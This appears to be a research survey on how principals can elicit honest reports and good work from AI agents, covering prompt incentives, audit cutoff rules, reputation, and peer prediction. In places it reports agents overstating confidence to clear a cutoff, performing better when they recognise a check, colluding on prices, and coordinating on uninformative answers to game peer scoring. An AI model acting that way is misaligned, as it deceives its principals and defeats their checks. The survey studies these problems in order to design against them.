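**Payoffs in a prompt** clearly changed the confidence reports in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, but they seem to have much less effect on the quality of models' work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, to learn which ones each model preferred. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a given outcome if the model won. Judges preferred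 the work done for a favoured outcome in 51.2% of comparisons, about the rate expected by chance. The models were able to do better work, since judges preferred the result in 76.8% of comparisons when the prompt instead urged the model to do its best.

Offers of money also had little effect. *Artificial Effort* (2026) found no significant change in accuracy when prompts promised payment, and argues that models have no effort to adjust because each query triggers a fixed computation. That claim is too strong, because direct encouragement did improve the writing in Zhou and Ackerman's tests. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a small Mistral model given a prompt about money reported higher motivation before a task (85.0, up from 81.0), but its performance score fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01.

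A model can change its confidence report more easily than the quality of its answer, because it only has to write a different number. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports a similar difference between hedging and accuracy in a small test of the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The model hedged in 13% to 17% of its answers when the prompt rewarded caution and in 4% when the prompt rewarded confidence. With a medium amount of reasoning, its accuracy was the same under both prompts.

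How a prompt presents the incentive also matters. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that statements such as "you are graded on accuracy" did not shift behaviour in any of the four tasks where it tested them. Incentives shifted behaviour only when they were part of the reward or the decision rule. The prompts of Zhou and colleagues described such a rule, in which a higher report could win a place. A model may treat the rule as a problem to solve without wanting the reward in any lasting sense. If so, a payment rule works only when the model can solve the problem, which would explain why a calculator makes so much difference.

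Training rewards don't require the model to understand or even see the scoring rule. Damani and colleagues showed that adding a Brier term to the reward can greatly improve calibration. But models trained with different proper scoring rules can behave differently, even though each rule rewards honesty in expectation. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports this result for models trained to forecast news events with five such rules.

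In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when selection counts toward such a reward. They sampled 32 answers per task from Qwen-2.5-7B, measured confidence by the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and kept the answer with the highest payoff, which was a Brier score plus a bonus for confidence above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.7, on tasks where the model's success rate was below 0.7, 65.8% of the kept answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% when answers were not chosen by payoff. Without the bonus, keeping the best-scoring answer halved the average Brier score, so the bonus caused the overconfidence.

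The model never saw the payoff in this experiment. The payoff only determined which of its answers survived, as readers' choices did in El and Zou's experiments. Training on the surviving answers would probably push a model towards reports just above the cutoff, but Lovén and colleagues didn't train one. They point out that a learner that tries only small changes might stay honest under a hard cutoff, since a slightly higher report would lower its payoff without getting it selected. Developers who set the reward know exactly how much selection adds to it, so they can cancel that benefit.

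An owner's gains and losses affect the model only through what the owner does. A company that pays a fine for its agent's false reports can rewrite the prompt, correct the reports statistically, retrain the model or withdraw it. It can also use software to calculate the best report, so the calculator in the experiments is more realistic here than it first appears. However, owners are the most likely to have outside benefits that a principal can't value, and a small owner may care a great deal about how much payments vary. The model may keep exaggerating until the owner notices the losses, and if new customers are worth more than the fines, the owner has no reason to stop it.

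## Spot checks on self-reported scores

A principal that pays agents by outcome has to find out how each job turned out. When checking is expensive, it may prefer to accept most reports and verify only a few. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, work out how few checks are enough. Their example is a home exam in which students report their own scores and can cheat freely. The examiner can make some students retake the exam in class under supervision, but wants to retest as few as possible.

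Each student has a competence between 0 and 1, which is the score she would get on average, and she wants the highest grade she can get. The examiner wants every grade to match the student's competence. Before the students report, the examiner announces how likely each report is to lead to a check and what grade will follow. The rule must meet three requirements:

- Honesty is a dominant strategy, so no lie brings a higher expected grade.
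- An honest student never gets a grade below her competence, even if other students lie.
- No grade is lower than −*x*, where *x* is the largest penalty the examiner can impose.

If *x* is 0, the worst the examiner can do to a liar is take away the whole grade. The second requirement matters because some students will misreport under any rule, by mistake or because they don't see why honesty benefits them, and honest students should not suffer for it. It also ensures that an honest student's grade is never too low, so the only grading error left is giving too high a grade. A good rule keeps both this excess and the number of checks low.

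### Three crude rules

The examiner could check every student, which makes every grade accurate but saves no work. Giving everyone full marks needs no checks and removes any reason to lie, but if competence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, grades are too high by 0.5 on average.

The third option is to check rarely and punish severely. Suppose the examiner checks 1% of students and gives exposed liars a grade of −200. If full marks are a grade of 1, a student who falsely claims them has an expected grade of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01, so nobody gains by lying, and honest students get the grades they deserve. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987), a study of tax collection and similar problems, connects this idea with the economists Becker and Stigler, who wrote about crime prevention. It also explains that the idea seldom works in practice, because people can't pay more than they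 own and the law forbids many harsh punishments. Similarly, a school can't impose a grade of −200 if the worst it can do is fail the student.

### The cutoff rule

Meir and colleagues find a better compromise. The examiner chooses a cutoff *g* and gives that grade, without a check, to anyone who reports *g* or less. The examiner checks a higher report *t* with probability

(*t* − *g*)/(*t* + *x*)

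A student who reports *t* gets *t* unless the examiner checks her report and finds that she lied, in which case she gets −*x*.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 and *x* is 0. The examiner checks a report of 0.8 with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A liar who claims 0.8 therefore gets away with it 62.5% of the time and expects 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. If the examiner can impose a penalty of 1, the probability falls to 0.3/1.8, or about 0.167, and the liar still expects 0.5. In general, a liar whom the examiner checks with probability *k* expects

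(1 − *k*)*t* − *kx* = *t* − *k*(*t* + *x*)

and the formula for the probability makes this equal to *g* for every claim above the cutoff. An honest student gets at least *g* anyway, so she can't gain by lying.

The examiner checks higher reported scores more often. With a cutoff of 0.5 and no penalty below zero, it checks half of the reports of 1 but 9% of the reports of 0.55. Making the chance of a check depend on the report can cause problems in other settings. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, for example, a model could avoid checks on a factor by reporting that the factor had no influence, unless the verifier set aside some checks that didn't depend on the report. Here an agent can also avoid a check by reporting a low score, but it then gets a low grade.

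The table shows what different cutoffs cost if competence is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Cutoff | Average overpayment | Students checked, no penalty below zero | Students checked, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 40% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 15% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 3% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

An examiner who chose at random between the first two crude rules would have to check everyone 75% of the time to get an average overpayment of 0.125. The cutoff rule gets the same average while checking 15% of the time.

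The best cutoff depends on what a check costs. *Combatting Fraud in Artificial Currency Based Government Benefits Programs* (2024) compares audit schemes by adding the audit budget to the excess payments, and an examiner could compare cutoffs the same way. If a check costs as much as overpaying one student by 0.1, and there is no penalty below zero, the total cost is lowest at a cutoff of about 0.175. The examiner then checks 52% of students and overpays by an average of 0.015 per student, for a total cost of about 0.067 per student, compared with 0.1 for checking everyone.

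Students below the cutoff gain nothing by being honest. With a cutoff of 0.5, a student with a competence of 0.3 gets 0.5 if she reports it and expects the same if she claims 0.8. If she needs 0.7 to pass the course, she may well prefer to gamble. Passing is an extra benefit, like being selected in the confidence experiments. If it is worth 0.2 to her, the examiner has to check half of the reports of 0.8, instead of 37.5%, to remove the temptation.

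### Using what the examiner knows about the class

The rule works best when scores cluster, because the examiner can put the cutoff near the bottom of the cluster. Few students then fall below the cutoff and receive more than their true score, and most honest reports are close enough to it to need few checks. Using the distribution of 2022 scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, Meir and colleagues calculate that checking 20% of students would keep the average excess over true scores below 5%, even with no penalty below zero.

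Knowing the lowest possible score helps too. Meir and colleagues apply the rule to US taxpayers in 2013, with a grade of 1 for someone who owes no tax. The top tax rate was about 40%, so nobody's grade was below 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.6, the tax authority would overpay nobody and audit 30% of taxpayers, provided it could take a liar's whole income. A cutoff of 0.75 would reduce the share audited to 14.6%, with an average overpayment of only 0.003. If some students have a competence of 0 and there is no penalty below zero, the examiner can avoid giving grades that are too high only by checking everyone. Those students have nothing to lose, so any chance of escaping a check would make a lie worthwhile.

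An examiner who doesn't know the distribution can estimate it from the reports. The examiner sets each student's cutoff using only the other students' reports, so no student can influence her own cutoff and honesty remains optimal. If the students are honest, this method needs no extra checks, and the average overpayment exceeds the target by at most 1/*n* in a class of *n* students, or 0.01 in a class of 100.

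### Why no other rule does better

Meir and colleagues prove that, for any rule that meets the three requirements, some cutoff rule checks no more students and overpays no more. They first raise the punishment for every exposed lie to the maximum, which doesn't affect honest students. Let *g* be the highest grade any liar can expect under the rule. Honest students must also expect at least *g*, or some of them would lie. So for students whose competence is below *g*, the examiner overpays at least as much as under a cutoff rule with cutoff *g*.

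The rule can't check less often than the cutoff rule either. An honest student who reports *t* and isn't checked must get at least *t*, and so must a liar who reports *t* and isn't checked, because the examiner can't tell them apart. If the examiner checks this report with probability *k*, the liar expects at least *t* − *k*(*t* + *x*). This can't exceed *g*, so *k* must be at least (*t* − *g*)/(*t* + *x*), which is the probability under the cutoff rule.

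The second half of the proof depends on the promise that honest students never get less than they deserve, whether or not the examiner checks them. Border and Sobel make no such promise. In their efficient schemes, taxpayers pay more at first and may get a rebate if an audit confirms their report. A similar bonus in the exam would let the examiner check fewer reports. With a cutoff of 0.5 and no penalty below zero, the examiner could give a report of 0.8 a grade of 0.714 if it is unchecked and full marks if a check confirms it. The examiner could then check 30% of these reports instead of 37.5%, and honest students would still get 0.8 on average while liars would still expect 0.5. But most honest students with a competence of 0.8 would go unchecked and get only 0.714.

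### When an honest student has a bad day

So far, we have assumed that a check reveals competence exactly. But an honest student with a competence of 0.8 might score 0.7 in the retake, and the cutoff rule would treat her as a liar. The examiner could ignore small differences, but students could then safely exaggerate by as much as the examiner ignores. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) describes this problem for audits with a known margin of error.

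Meir and colleagues relax the second requirement, so that an honest student must get at least her competence on average, though not every time. They then build three rules from proper scoring rules. One such scoring rule gives a student who reports *r* and scores *s* in the retake a grade of

2*rs* − *r*²

A student with competence *t* expects *t*² − (*r* − *t*)², which is highest when she reports *t*.

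Meir and colleagues show that if unchecked students get the score they report, this formula makes honesty the best strategy only when the examiner checks everyone. Suppose the examiner checks half the class at random. A student with a competence of 0.5 then expects a score of 0.375 if she is honest and 0.5 if she claims full marks.

Their first rule solves the problem by making each student's average grade, over the cases with and without a check, follow the scoring rule. The examiner checks a report *r* with probability *r*. An unchecked student gets *r* + 0.25, and a checked student gets 2*s* − 0.75, so her expected grade is

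*r*(2*t* − 0.75) + (1 − *r*)(*r* + 0.25) = 0.25 + *t*² − (*r* − *t*)²

A student with a competence of 0.8 expects a grade of 0.89 if she is honest and 0.85 if she claims full marks. She can't gain by failing the retake on purpose, because a higher score always raises her grade.

Honest students get a fair grade only on average. If two honest students both have a competence of 0.5, one who is checked and scores exactly 0.5 gets a grade of 0.25, while one who is not checked gets 0.75. The rule also needs many checks. With competence spread evenly, the examiner checks half the class and gives grades that are 0.083 too high on average. If retakes were exact, the cutoff rule could achieve the same average excess with the same largest penalty, 0.75, by checking about 11% of the class.

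The second rule generalizes the first with two adjustable numbers. Adjusting one brings average grades closer to competence but requires more checks or larger penalties. Adjusting the other reduces the checks but increases the largest penalty, often steeply. At one setting, checking 33% of students instead of 67% raises the largest penalty from 0.35 to 3.85. The next table compares this rule with the cutoff rule when competence is spread evenly and the largest penalty is 1.

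| Average overpayment | Students checked, noisy retakes | Students checked, exact retakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 45% | 10% |
| 0.048 | 51% | 14% |
| 0.034 | 56% | 16% |

In calculations with the SAT scores, the cutoff rule with exact checks and no penalty below zero also did better than the noisy rule with a high penalty. For noisy checks, Meir and colleagues have no good rule for an examiner who would accept more overpayment in return for far fewer checks. If penalties below zero are also ruled out, they conjecture that no rule does better than choosing at random between checking everyone and paying everyone.

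The third rule needs almost no checks, but the examiner must know exactly how many students are at each level of competence, though not who they are. Suppose three students have a competence of 0.9 and four report it. The examiner calls in all four and grades them with a scoring rule that gives honest students almost exactly their competence on average. If several levels have too many reports, the examiner checks only the highest of them. The examiner therefore always checks the student with the highest false report, who would do better to be honest. Everyone reporting honestly is the only outcome in which no student can gain by changing her report alone, and the examiner then checks nobody. Meir and colleagues call this a toy mechanism because an examiner would hardly ever have such exact information.

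All these results are calculations from score distributions. No students took part, so the results don't show whether people would understand the rules well enough to report honestly.

### What earlier economists wanted from audits

Economists began studying costly checks in the 1970s, mostly for other purposes. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asks how two parties should share risk when only one of them can see its earnings and audits use up resources. After accounting for audit costs, the best contract maximizes one party's expected utility while guaranteeing the other a certain level. If audits are not random, this contract looks like an ordinary loan. The borrower pays a fixed sum and is audited only if it says it can't pay.

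The examiner checks high reports, but Townsend's lender audits low ones, because a borrower gains by claiming to have less than they do. In Border and Sobel's model of taxation, the probability of an audit also falls as reported wealth rises. Townsend also shows that random audits can do better than fixed ones. If the punishment for lying can be severe enough, the probability of an audit can be close to zero, as in the third crude rule.

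Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, consider a principal with one prize to give, such as a research grant, and several candidates who all want it. The principal can't charge for the prize and wants to maximise the good it does, minus the cost of checks. Under the best rule, the principal names a favoured candidate in advance, who gets the prize without a check unless another candidate makes a strong enough claim. In that case, the principal checks whichever candidate has the highest claimed value minus the cost of checking, and awards them the prize if the claim is true. For example, if each candidate's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and a check costs 0.05, another candidate must claim at least about 0.32 to trigger a check. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, give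 a simpler proof that the best rule uses a threshold.

The examiner wants an accurate grade for every student, while a principal with one prize doesn't need accurate scores for the losers. The cutoff rule also assumes that students don't compete, so one student's high grade doesn't lower another's. The rule is therefore a better fit for a principal that pays each agent for its quality than for a router that must choose one agent for a task.

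### What the checks must be able to do

If the cutoff rule works, every check confirms an honest report, so once the reports are in, the examiner has little reason to carry out the checks. Students who expect the examiner to skip them will lie. Border and Sobel assume that the principal can commit to its audits but don't explain how. Widespread lying could also overwhelm the examiner. In a class of 100 with evenly spread competence, a cutoff of 0.5 and no penalty below zero, the examiner expects to check about 15 students. If all the students claimed full marks, the examiner would expect to check about 50. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) also considers audit rates that depend on how many agents make each report, which would let a principal plan for this.

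A check must also be good at exposing lies. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) combines the chance of an audit and the chance that it catches a lie into one probability of detection. If a retake exposed only half of the liars, the examiner would have to check 75% of the reports of 0.8 instead of 37.5%. If it exposed fewer than 37.5% of them, even checking every report of 0.8 would not be enough. A check that takes little effort can also do harm. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that face-to-face audits generally made taxpayers much more compliant afterwards, while audits by mail sometimes made them less so.

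The check has to measure the same ability as the original task. Suppose a student would score 0.8 at home but only 0.7 under supervision, because the classroom makes her nervous. Under the first rule for noisy checks, her best strategy is to report 0.7. If she honestly reports 0.8, she expects a grade of 0.73, less than she deserves for the home exam. The examiner can sometimes do better by choosing the retake based on the student's claim. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (2025) shows that if one test is best at distinguishing people with a certain ability from everyone else, the examiner loses nothing by giving that test to those who claim the ability.

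For an AI agent, a check could mean re-running a task. A single run can't confirm or refute a claimed 80% success rate, because the agent can only pass or fail it. Repeated runs give a better estimate but can be expensive. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI research agents, calculates that it takes 90 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 5% or more with 99% confidence, and 459 to rule out a rate of 1% or more. The re-runs must use the same model and tools as the agent's ordinary work. If the agent can tell that a run is a check, it may work more carefully than usual, and its score will overstate its normal performance. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes drawing tests from large, changing collections and letting certificates expire. This makes it harder to memorize the answers, but the agent may still recognize a test.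 Checking a random sample of finished work would avoid this problem, since the agent can't go back and improve it.

The principal may only be able to withhold an agent's payment. If re-runs are also noisy, Meir and colleagues know of no rule better than choosing at random between checking everyone and paying everyone. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* uses exclusion from future rounds as the punishment, which can deter an agent that values the later work. But according to *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a single audit rate deters only the agents that would lose enough if caught, and a firm that weighs the benefit of deterrence against the cost of audits will often do best to leave some cheating undeterred.

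## Track records and comparison among peers

A principal can't audit every kind of work. The right answer to a research question may be unknown, and checking one review of a large program can take as much work as doing the review again. The principal can instead look at how the agent has done over many jobs, or compare its report with other agents' reports on the same job.

### How a record disciplines an agent

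*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (2025), a position paper on AI agents as workers, models the client's problem formally but includes no experiment. A client can see neither an agent's ability nor its effort, so a good agent may struggle to get paid what it is worth, especially when it is new. Reputation helps with both problems because good results bring an agent more work later. After a bad result, a client can avoid the agent without knowing whether inability or carelessness was the cause.

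A follow-up that shares two of the authors does include experiments. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated job market called AI-Work. In each round, a language-model agent either bids a price for some jobs or trains one of its skills. The platform awards jobs by price and public reputation, since nobody can observe skill directly. Each finished job gets a quality score between 0 and 1, which updates the agent's reputation. With the settings of one experiment, the reputation is

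(*G* + *a*)/(*G* + *B* + 1)

where *G* adds up the agent's past scores, *B* adds up how far each score fell short of 1, and *a* is a starting score for newcomers, taken from the community as a whole. Before adding a new job, the platform multiplies *G* and *B* by 0.85, so old jobs gradually stop counting.

Suppose *a* is 0.6 and an agent has a long record of jobs scoring 0.9. Its reputation is about 0.86, and one job scoring 0 lowers it to 0.74. If the platform gave old jobs full weight, the same failure after 100 jobs would lower the agent's reputation only from 0.897 to 0.888. Giving old jobs less weight therefore gives an established agent a reason to stay careful, but it also makes reputation depend more on luck.

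In most of the experiments, winners received a flat fee, so reputation was the only reward for good work. When Chiu and colleagues made pay rise with quality, the average benefit to clients increased from 0.31 to 0.66, so reputation alone was evidently a weak incentive in this market. But clients can't pay for quality if they can't measure it. The agents in AI-Work also made no claims about their skills, so the experiments don't show whether agents overstate their skills less when their reputation is at stake.

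### Starting again under a new name

An agent whose jobs score 0.4 on average would end up with a reputation of about 0.43 under this formula. If it could register under a new name, it would start again at 0.6.

Friedman and Resnick (2001) show in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that easy name changes cause a loss that no social convention can remove. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 while the victim loses 1, and two cheaters earn nothing. If names are permanent, everyone cooperates, because other players punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. If names are free, a player can cheat, earn 1 more than by cooperating, and come back as a newcomer.

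The remedy is to let established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway. If players stay for ten rounds on average, an established player has to cheat in about 58% of its meetings with newcomers to make name changes unprofitable. The average payoff then falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium gives a substantially higher average payoff. For AI agents, the equivalent could be low pay for the first few jobs, even for honest newcomers.

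An entry fee makes the dues explicit, but a single fee works badly when some players are much richer than others. Suppose a rich player cares about a dollar only a hundredth as much as a poor one. To deter a rich player who would gain 1 from cheating, the fee must be worth more than 1 to that player, and therefore more than 100 to the poor player. The poor player can expect at most 10 from ten rounds of cooperation, so they stay out. An agent market would have the same problem if large companies and individual developers paid the same fee.

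Friedman and Resnick prefer a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once per market. An intermediary checks who is applying, and encryption prevents it from learning which pseudonym the person receives. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly proposes tying every AI agent's identity to a verified principal. The market then needs a trusted body to verify principals, and an owner might still evade the check by having other people register agents.

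### When a good name is worth selling out

A good reputation can give an agent a reason to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that attracts more business as its reputation grows. In each period, the agent can either serve its clients honestly for a fee or take some of the money they have entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation.

In their numerical example, the agent earns 6 cents for every dollar entrusted to it, or can take 70 cents by cheating. Suppose reputations change very slowly and the agent values income in the next period at 90% of income now. Keeping an extra dollar of business forever is then worth

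0.06/(1 − 0.9) = 0.60

to an honest agent. Since cheating brings 0.70, each extra dollar of business makes cheating more tempting. If the agent valued the next period's income at 95%, honesty would be worth 1.20 per dollar, and a growing reputation would make it more trustworthy.

A stake can make honesty worth more than cheating. If the agent must deposit 20 cents per dollar and loses the deposit when it cheats, cheating brings only 50 cents. But the deposit also costs honest agents the return they could have earned on the money. If that return is 2% per period, the cost is 0.4 cents per dollar, about 7% of the fee, and honesty is still worth 56 cents. At 5%, honesty would be worth 50 cents, the same as cheating.

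### Reputations for sale

Cheap names also let an agent's owner create fake customers. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents, includes a registry where clients can leave feedback. Its contracts have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found widespread manipulation through fake identities on all three blockchains it examined. A single feedback record, costing between 0.3 and 5.5 cents, was enough to fabricate a reputation. According to *AgentValve* (2026), one top rating would lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90.

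One defence is to count only feedback from customers who paid. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, go further and calculate ratings from payments alone, using 66 million agent transactions worth $6.1 million. They trace chains of payments from a buyer through the providers and customers it already has reason to trust, so fake customers outside that network add little to a provider's rating. In simulations, manipulating the ratings seen by 813 buyers cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that recommends what similar buyers have used.

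A payment shows that a customer bought something, but not that the work was good. Many customers may have paid for reviews whose errors they never noticed. A provider without customers also has no payments to trace, so the method protects buyers partly by making newcomers harder to find.

### Old records and empty ones

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classical reputation systems assume stable identities and don't handle changes to an agent's code. If the agent with the reputation of 0.86 switches to a cheaper model and then scores only 0.4 on each job, its reputation under the AI-Work formula is still 0.62 after five more jobs. After the sixth, it drops below 0.6, and the owner would do better to register the agent under a new name.

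A market could keep a separate record for each version of an agent, but then even a proven agent would have to start a new record after every improvement. Letting a new version inherit part of the old record would reduce this problem. The market would still need a way to detect updates, because an owner might hide a change of model to keep a good record, or announce a change that makes no difference to escape a bad one.

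Newcomers struggle to get work without a track record, which they can't build until they get work. This problem may be worse for AI agents than for people, because an agent can run many copies at once and take every job it is likely to win. In AI-Work, inequality between agents was high with only one type of job, with a Gini coefficient of 0.70 (0 means perfect equality). It fell to 0.24 with 64 types of job and a separate reputation for each, because agents could specialize.

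Trial tasks give a newcomer its first results. AI-Work tests agents when they train or fail to win a bid, and adds the results to their reputations. Someone has to pay for the tests and know the right answers, and an agent may work harder on a trial than on later jobs. Friedman and Resnick consider slow starts less efficient than dues, because in a slow start the newcomer's loss benefits nobody. But in their model, reputation serves only to motivate players to behave well. A trial also shows what an agent can do, which may make it worthwhile when ability varies a lot.

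### Paying a reviewer for predicting its peer

A track record requires some evidence about past results. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) showed in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* how to reward honest reports without such evidence, by scoring each report on how well it predicts what another reviewer will say. Economists call this peer prediction.

Suppose two agents each examine the same suspected software bug. Half of such bugs are real, and each agent judges correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. An agent that judges the bug to be real should expect its peer to agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The principal therefore treats the report "real" as a forecast of 0.82 that the peer will also say "real", and the report "false" as a forecast of 0.18, and pays the agent the Brier reward for that forecast. The table shows the expected payment to one agent.

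| Agent's reports | Peer reports honestly | Peer always says "real" |
|---|---|---|
| What it found | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Always "real" | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| The opposite of what it found | 0.44 | 0.65 |

If the peer is honest, the agent earns the most by reporting honestly too, even though nobody learns which bugs are real. Honest reports earn 0.20 more than a constant answer. That is also the agent's gain from examining the bug, so the principal must scale up the payments if the work costs the agent more than that.

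Rewarding agents for agreeing would work in this example but fail when one answer is rare. If only one suspected bug in twenty is real, an agent that judges a bug to be real should expect its peer to agree 36% of the time, so a reward for agreement would lead it to say "false". Under the rule of Miller and colleagues, saying "real" counts as forecasting a 0.36 probability that the peer says "real", and saying "false" counts as forecasting 0.10. The agent's expected score is 0.77 if it says "real" and 0.71 if it says "false".

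*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models when strong supervision is unavailable, and reports that the method resists deception.

### Learning the right payments

To turn reports into forecasts, the principal has to know how often bugs are real and how accurate the agents are. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) shows how the principal can learn what it needs while the agents work. The key quantity is the probability that one agent makes a particular finding, given what another agent found.

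Two agents that label pictures as cats or tigers illustrate the danger of wrong estimates. The two animals are equally common, each agent is 90% accurate, and looking at a picture costs an agent 0.1. The cheapest suitable scheme pays each agent 5/32 when their labels agree and charges each 5/32 when they don't. An honest agent then expects to earn exactly 0.1, just enough to cover its cost. If the agents were only 80% accurate, they would expect about 0.056 and would stop looking. Paying and charging 1 instead would keep them honest in both cases, but at 90% accuracy the principal would pay each agent an average of 0.64 per picture for work that costs 0.1.

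The mechanism of Han and colleagues starts with generous payments and reduces them as the estimates improve:

1. For an initial period, the principal buys the true answers from an outside expert and rewards agents for matching them.
2. It uses the reports to estimate how the agents' findings are related.
3. It sets payments for which honesty would be best under any probabilities close to these estimates.
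4. It keeps the payments fixed for a while, then estimates again from all the reports so far and repeats the third step with a smaller safety margin. Each period lasts twice as long as the one before.

If the other agents are honest, honesty is every agent's best strategy in every round, with a probability the principal can choose in advance. Ignoring slower-growing factors, the total overpayment grows with the number of agents times the square root of the number of jobs. A hundred times as many jobs therefore lead to about ten times the total overpayment, or a tenth as much per job. Han and colleagues prove that no mechanism with the same guarantee can achieve slower growth in every case.

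The initial period can be expensive. In a simulation with three agents and a million jobs, it lasted roughly 100,000 jobs, and each true answer cost 3. The answers alone cost about 300,000, compared with 900,000 for all the agents' work. In 1,000 runs of the simulation, lying would never have earned an agent more than honesty. But the simulated agents were always honest, and the researchers calculated what lies would have earned. The result therefore confirms the mathematics and doesn't test how language models would respond.

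The guarantee also assumes that agents maximize only their current payment. An agent that planned ahead might misreport early to distort the estimates and raise its later payments. The estimates would also be wrong if an agent's accuracy changed enough, for example after a model update.

### Agreement without information

Peer prediction has a second equilibrium, worse for the principal, in which both agents always give the same answer. In the table, two agents that always say "real" earn 0.97 each, compared with 0.85 for honest work, and they save the effort of looking. Under the picture-labeling rule that pays 1 for agreement, two agents that always say "cat" earn 1 each, while honest agents earn 0.54 after their costs.

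Han and colleagues cite a mechanism under which no equilibrium rewards agents more than honesty does. A simple rule with the same aim scores two agents on how often they agree about the same bug, minus how often their answers about different bugs agree. In the example, honest agents score 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32, while agents that always say "real" score 1 − 1 = 0. But agents could defeat this rule by basing their answers on something irrelevant that varies from bug to bug. If both said "real" whenever the file name had an even number of letters and "not real" otherwise, and half of the names were even, they would score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, more than honest agents do.

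Copies of one model may find such a convention without arranging it. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents independently chose "mvp-game-loop" as the name for a branch of their code. In another, agents competed as sellers with identical costs, and those given a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents still matched one another's prices to the penny without direct communication, by watching a public list. Neither experiment involved payments for honest reports, but they suggest that keeping agents from talking to each other may not prevent collusion.

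Even when agents are honest, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right if they share errors. Suppose two agents each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions, and 94% of the answers they agree on are right. If the second agent instead makes the same judgment as the first on a random half of the questions, and their errors are independent on the rest, they agree on 84% of questions, but only 86% of those answers are right. If they always make the same judgment, they agree on every question, and 80% of those answers are right, the same as for either agent alone.

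Shared errors don't necessarily weaken the incentive to report honestly. In the analysis by Han and colleagues, that incentive depends only on how the agents' findings are related, regardless of the cause. An agent and its peer can therefore both have an incentive to report what they found, even when they agree on a wrong answer. A principal that pays for agreement may even pay more to agents that make the same mistakes than to equally accurate agents that make different ones.

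Using models from different developers should help, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. In Chenyu Zhou's experiment with self-graded mathematics, judges from three model families all accepted the same wrong answers more than half the time. A principal needs some questions with known answers to measure how often models are right when they agree, so it can't avoid direct checks entirely.

### Forty-five agents hunting for bugs

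Anthropic also tried peer review on real work. It gave 45 agents the same instructions to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submitted vulnerability was valid and new.

The group, running Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while independent agents running the same model found 21 using 6.5 million. The group used about a third as many tokens per vulnerability, but it could search anywhere, whereas the independent agents had to search each project's core code. Roughly half of the group's vulnerabilities were outside the core code. When Anthropic counted only the ones in core code, the two methods seemed comparable per token. The two sets shared only 12 vulnerabilities,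 so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found.

The experiment shows that a large group of agents can produce many findings that pass an arbiter, but it provides little evidence on whether peer review made the findings more reliable. Anthropic doesn't report how many claims the reviewers or the arbiter rejected, or how often the arbiter was wrong, and there was no comparison group without peer review. The agents also built tools and specialized in certain kinds of vulnerability, which could explain their success equally well. Anthropic doesn't describe any reward for getting a claim accepted, so the experiment doesn't show how reviewers would treat peers with a reason to exaggerate.

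Two other Anthropic tests are more relevant to what reviewers can catch. In one, an agent had to make decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have spotted the liar from contradictions. As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' decision accuracy fell to 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85.

In the other test, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, and the decisive evidence was split among individual members. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%. A lone reviewer that notices a flaw may therefore fail to persuade the rest. If reviewers submitted their verdicts and evidence before seeing anyone else's, the arbiter would at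 least see the objection.

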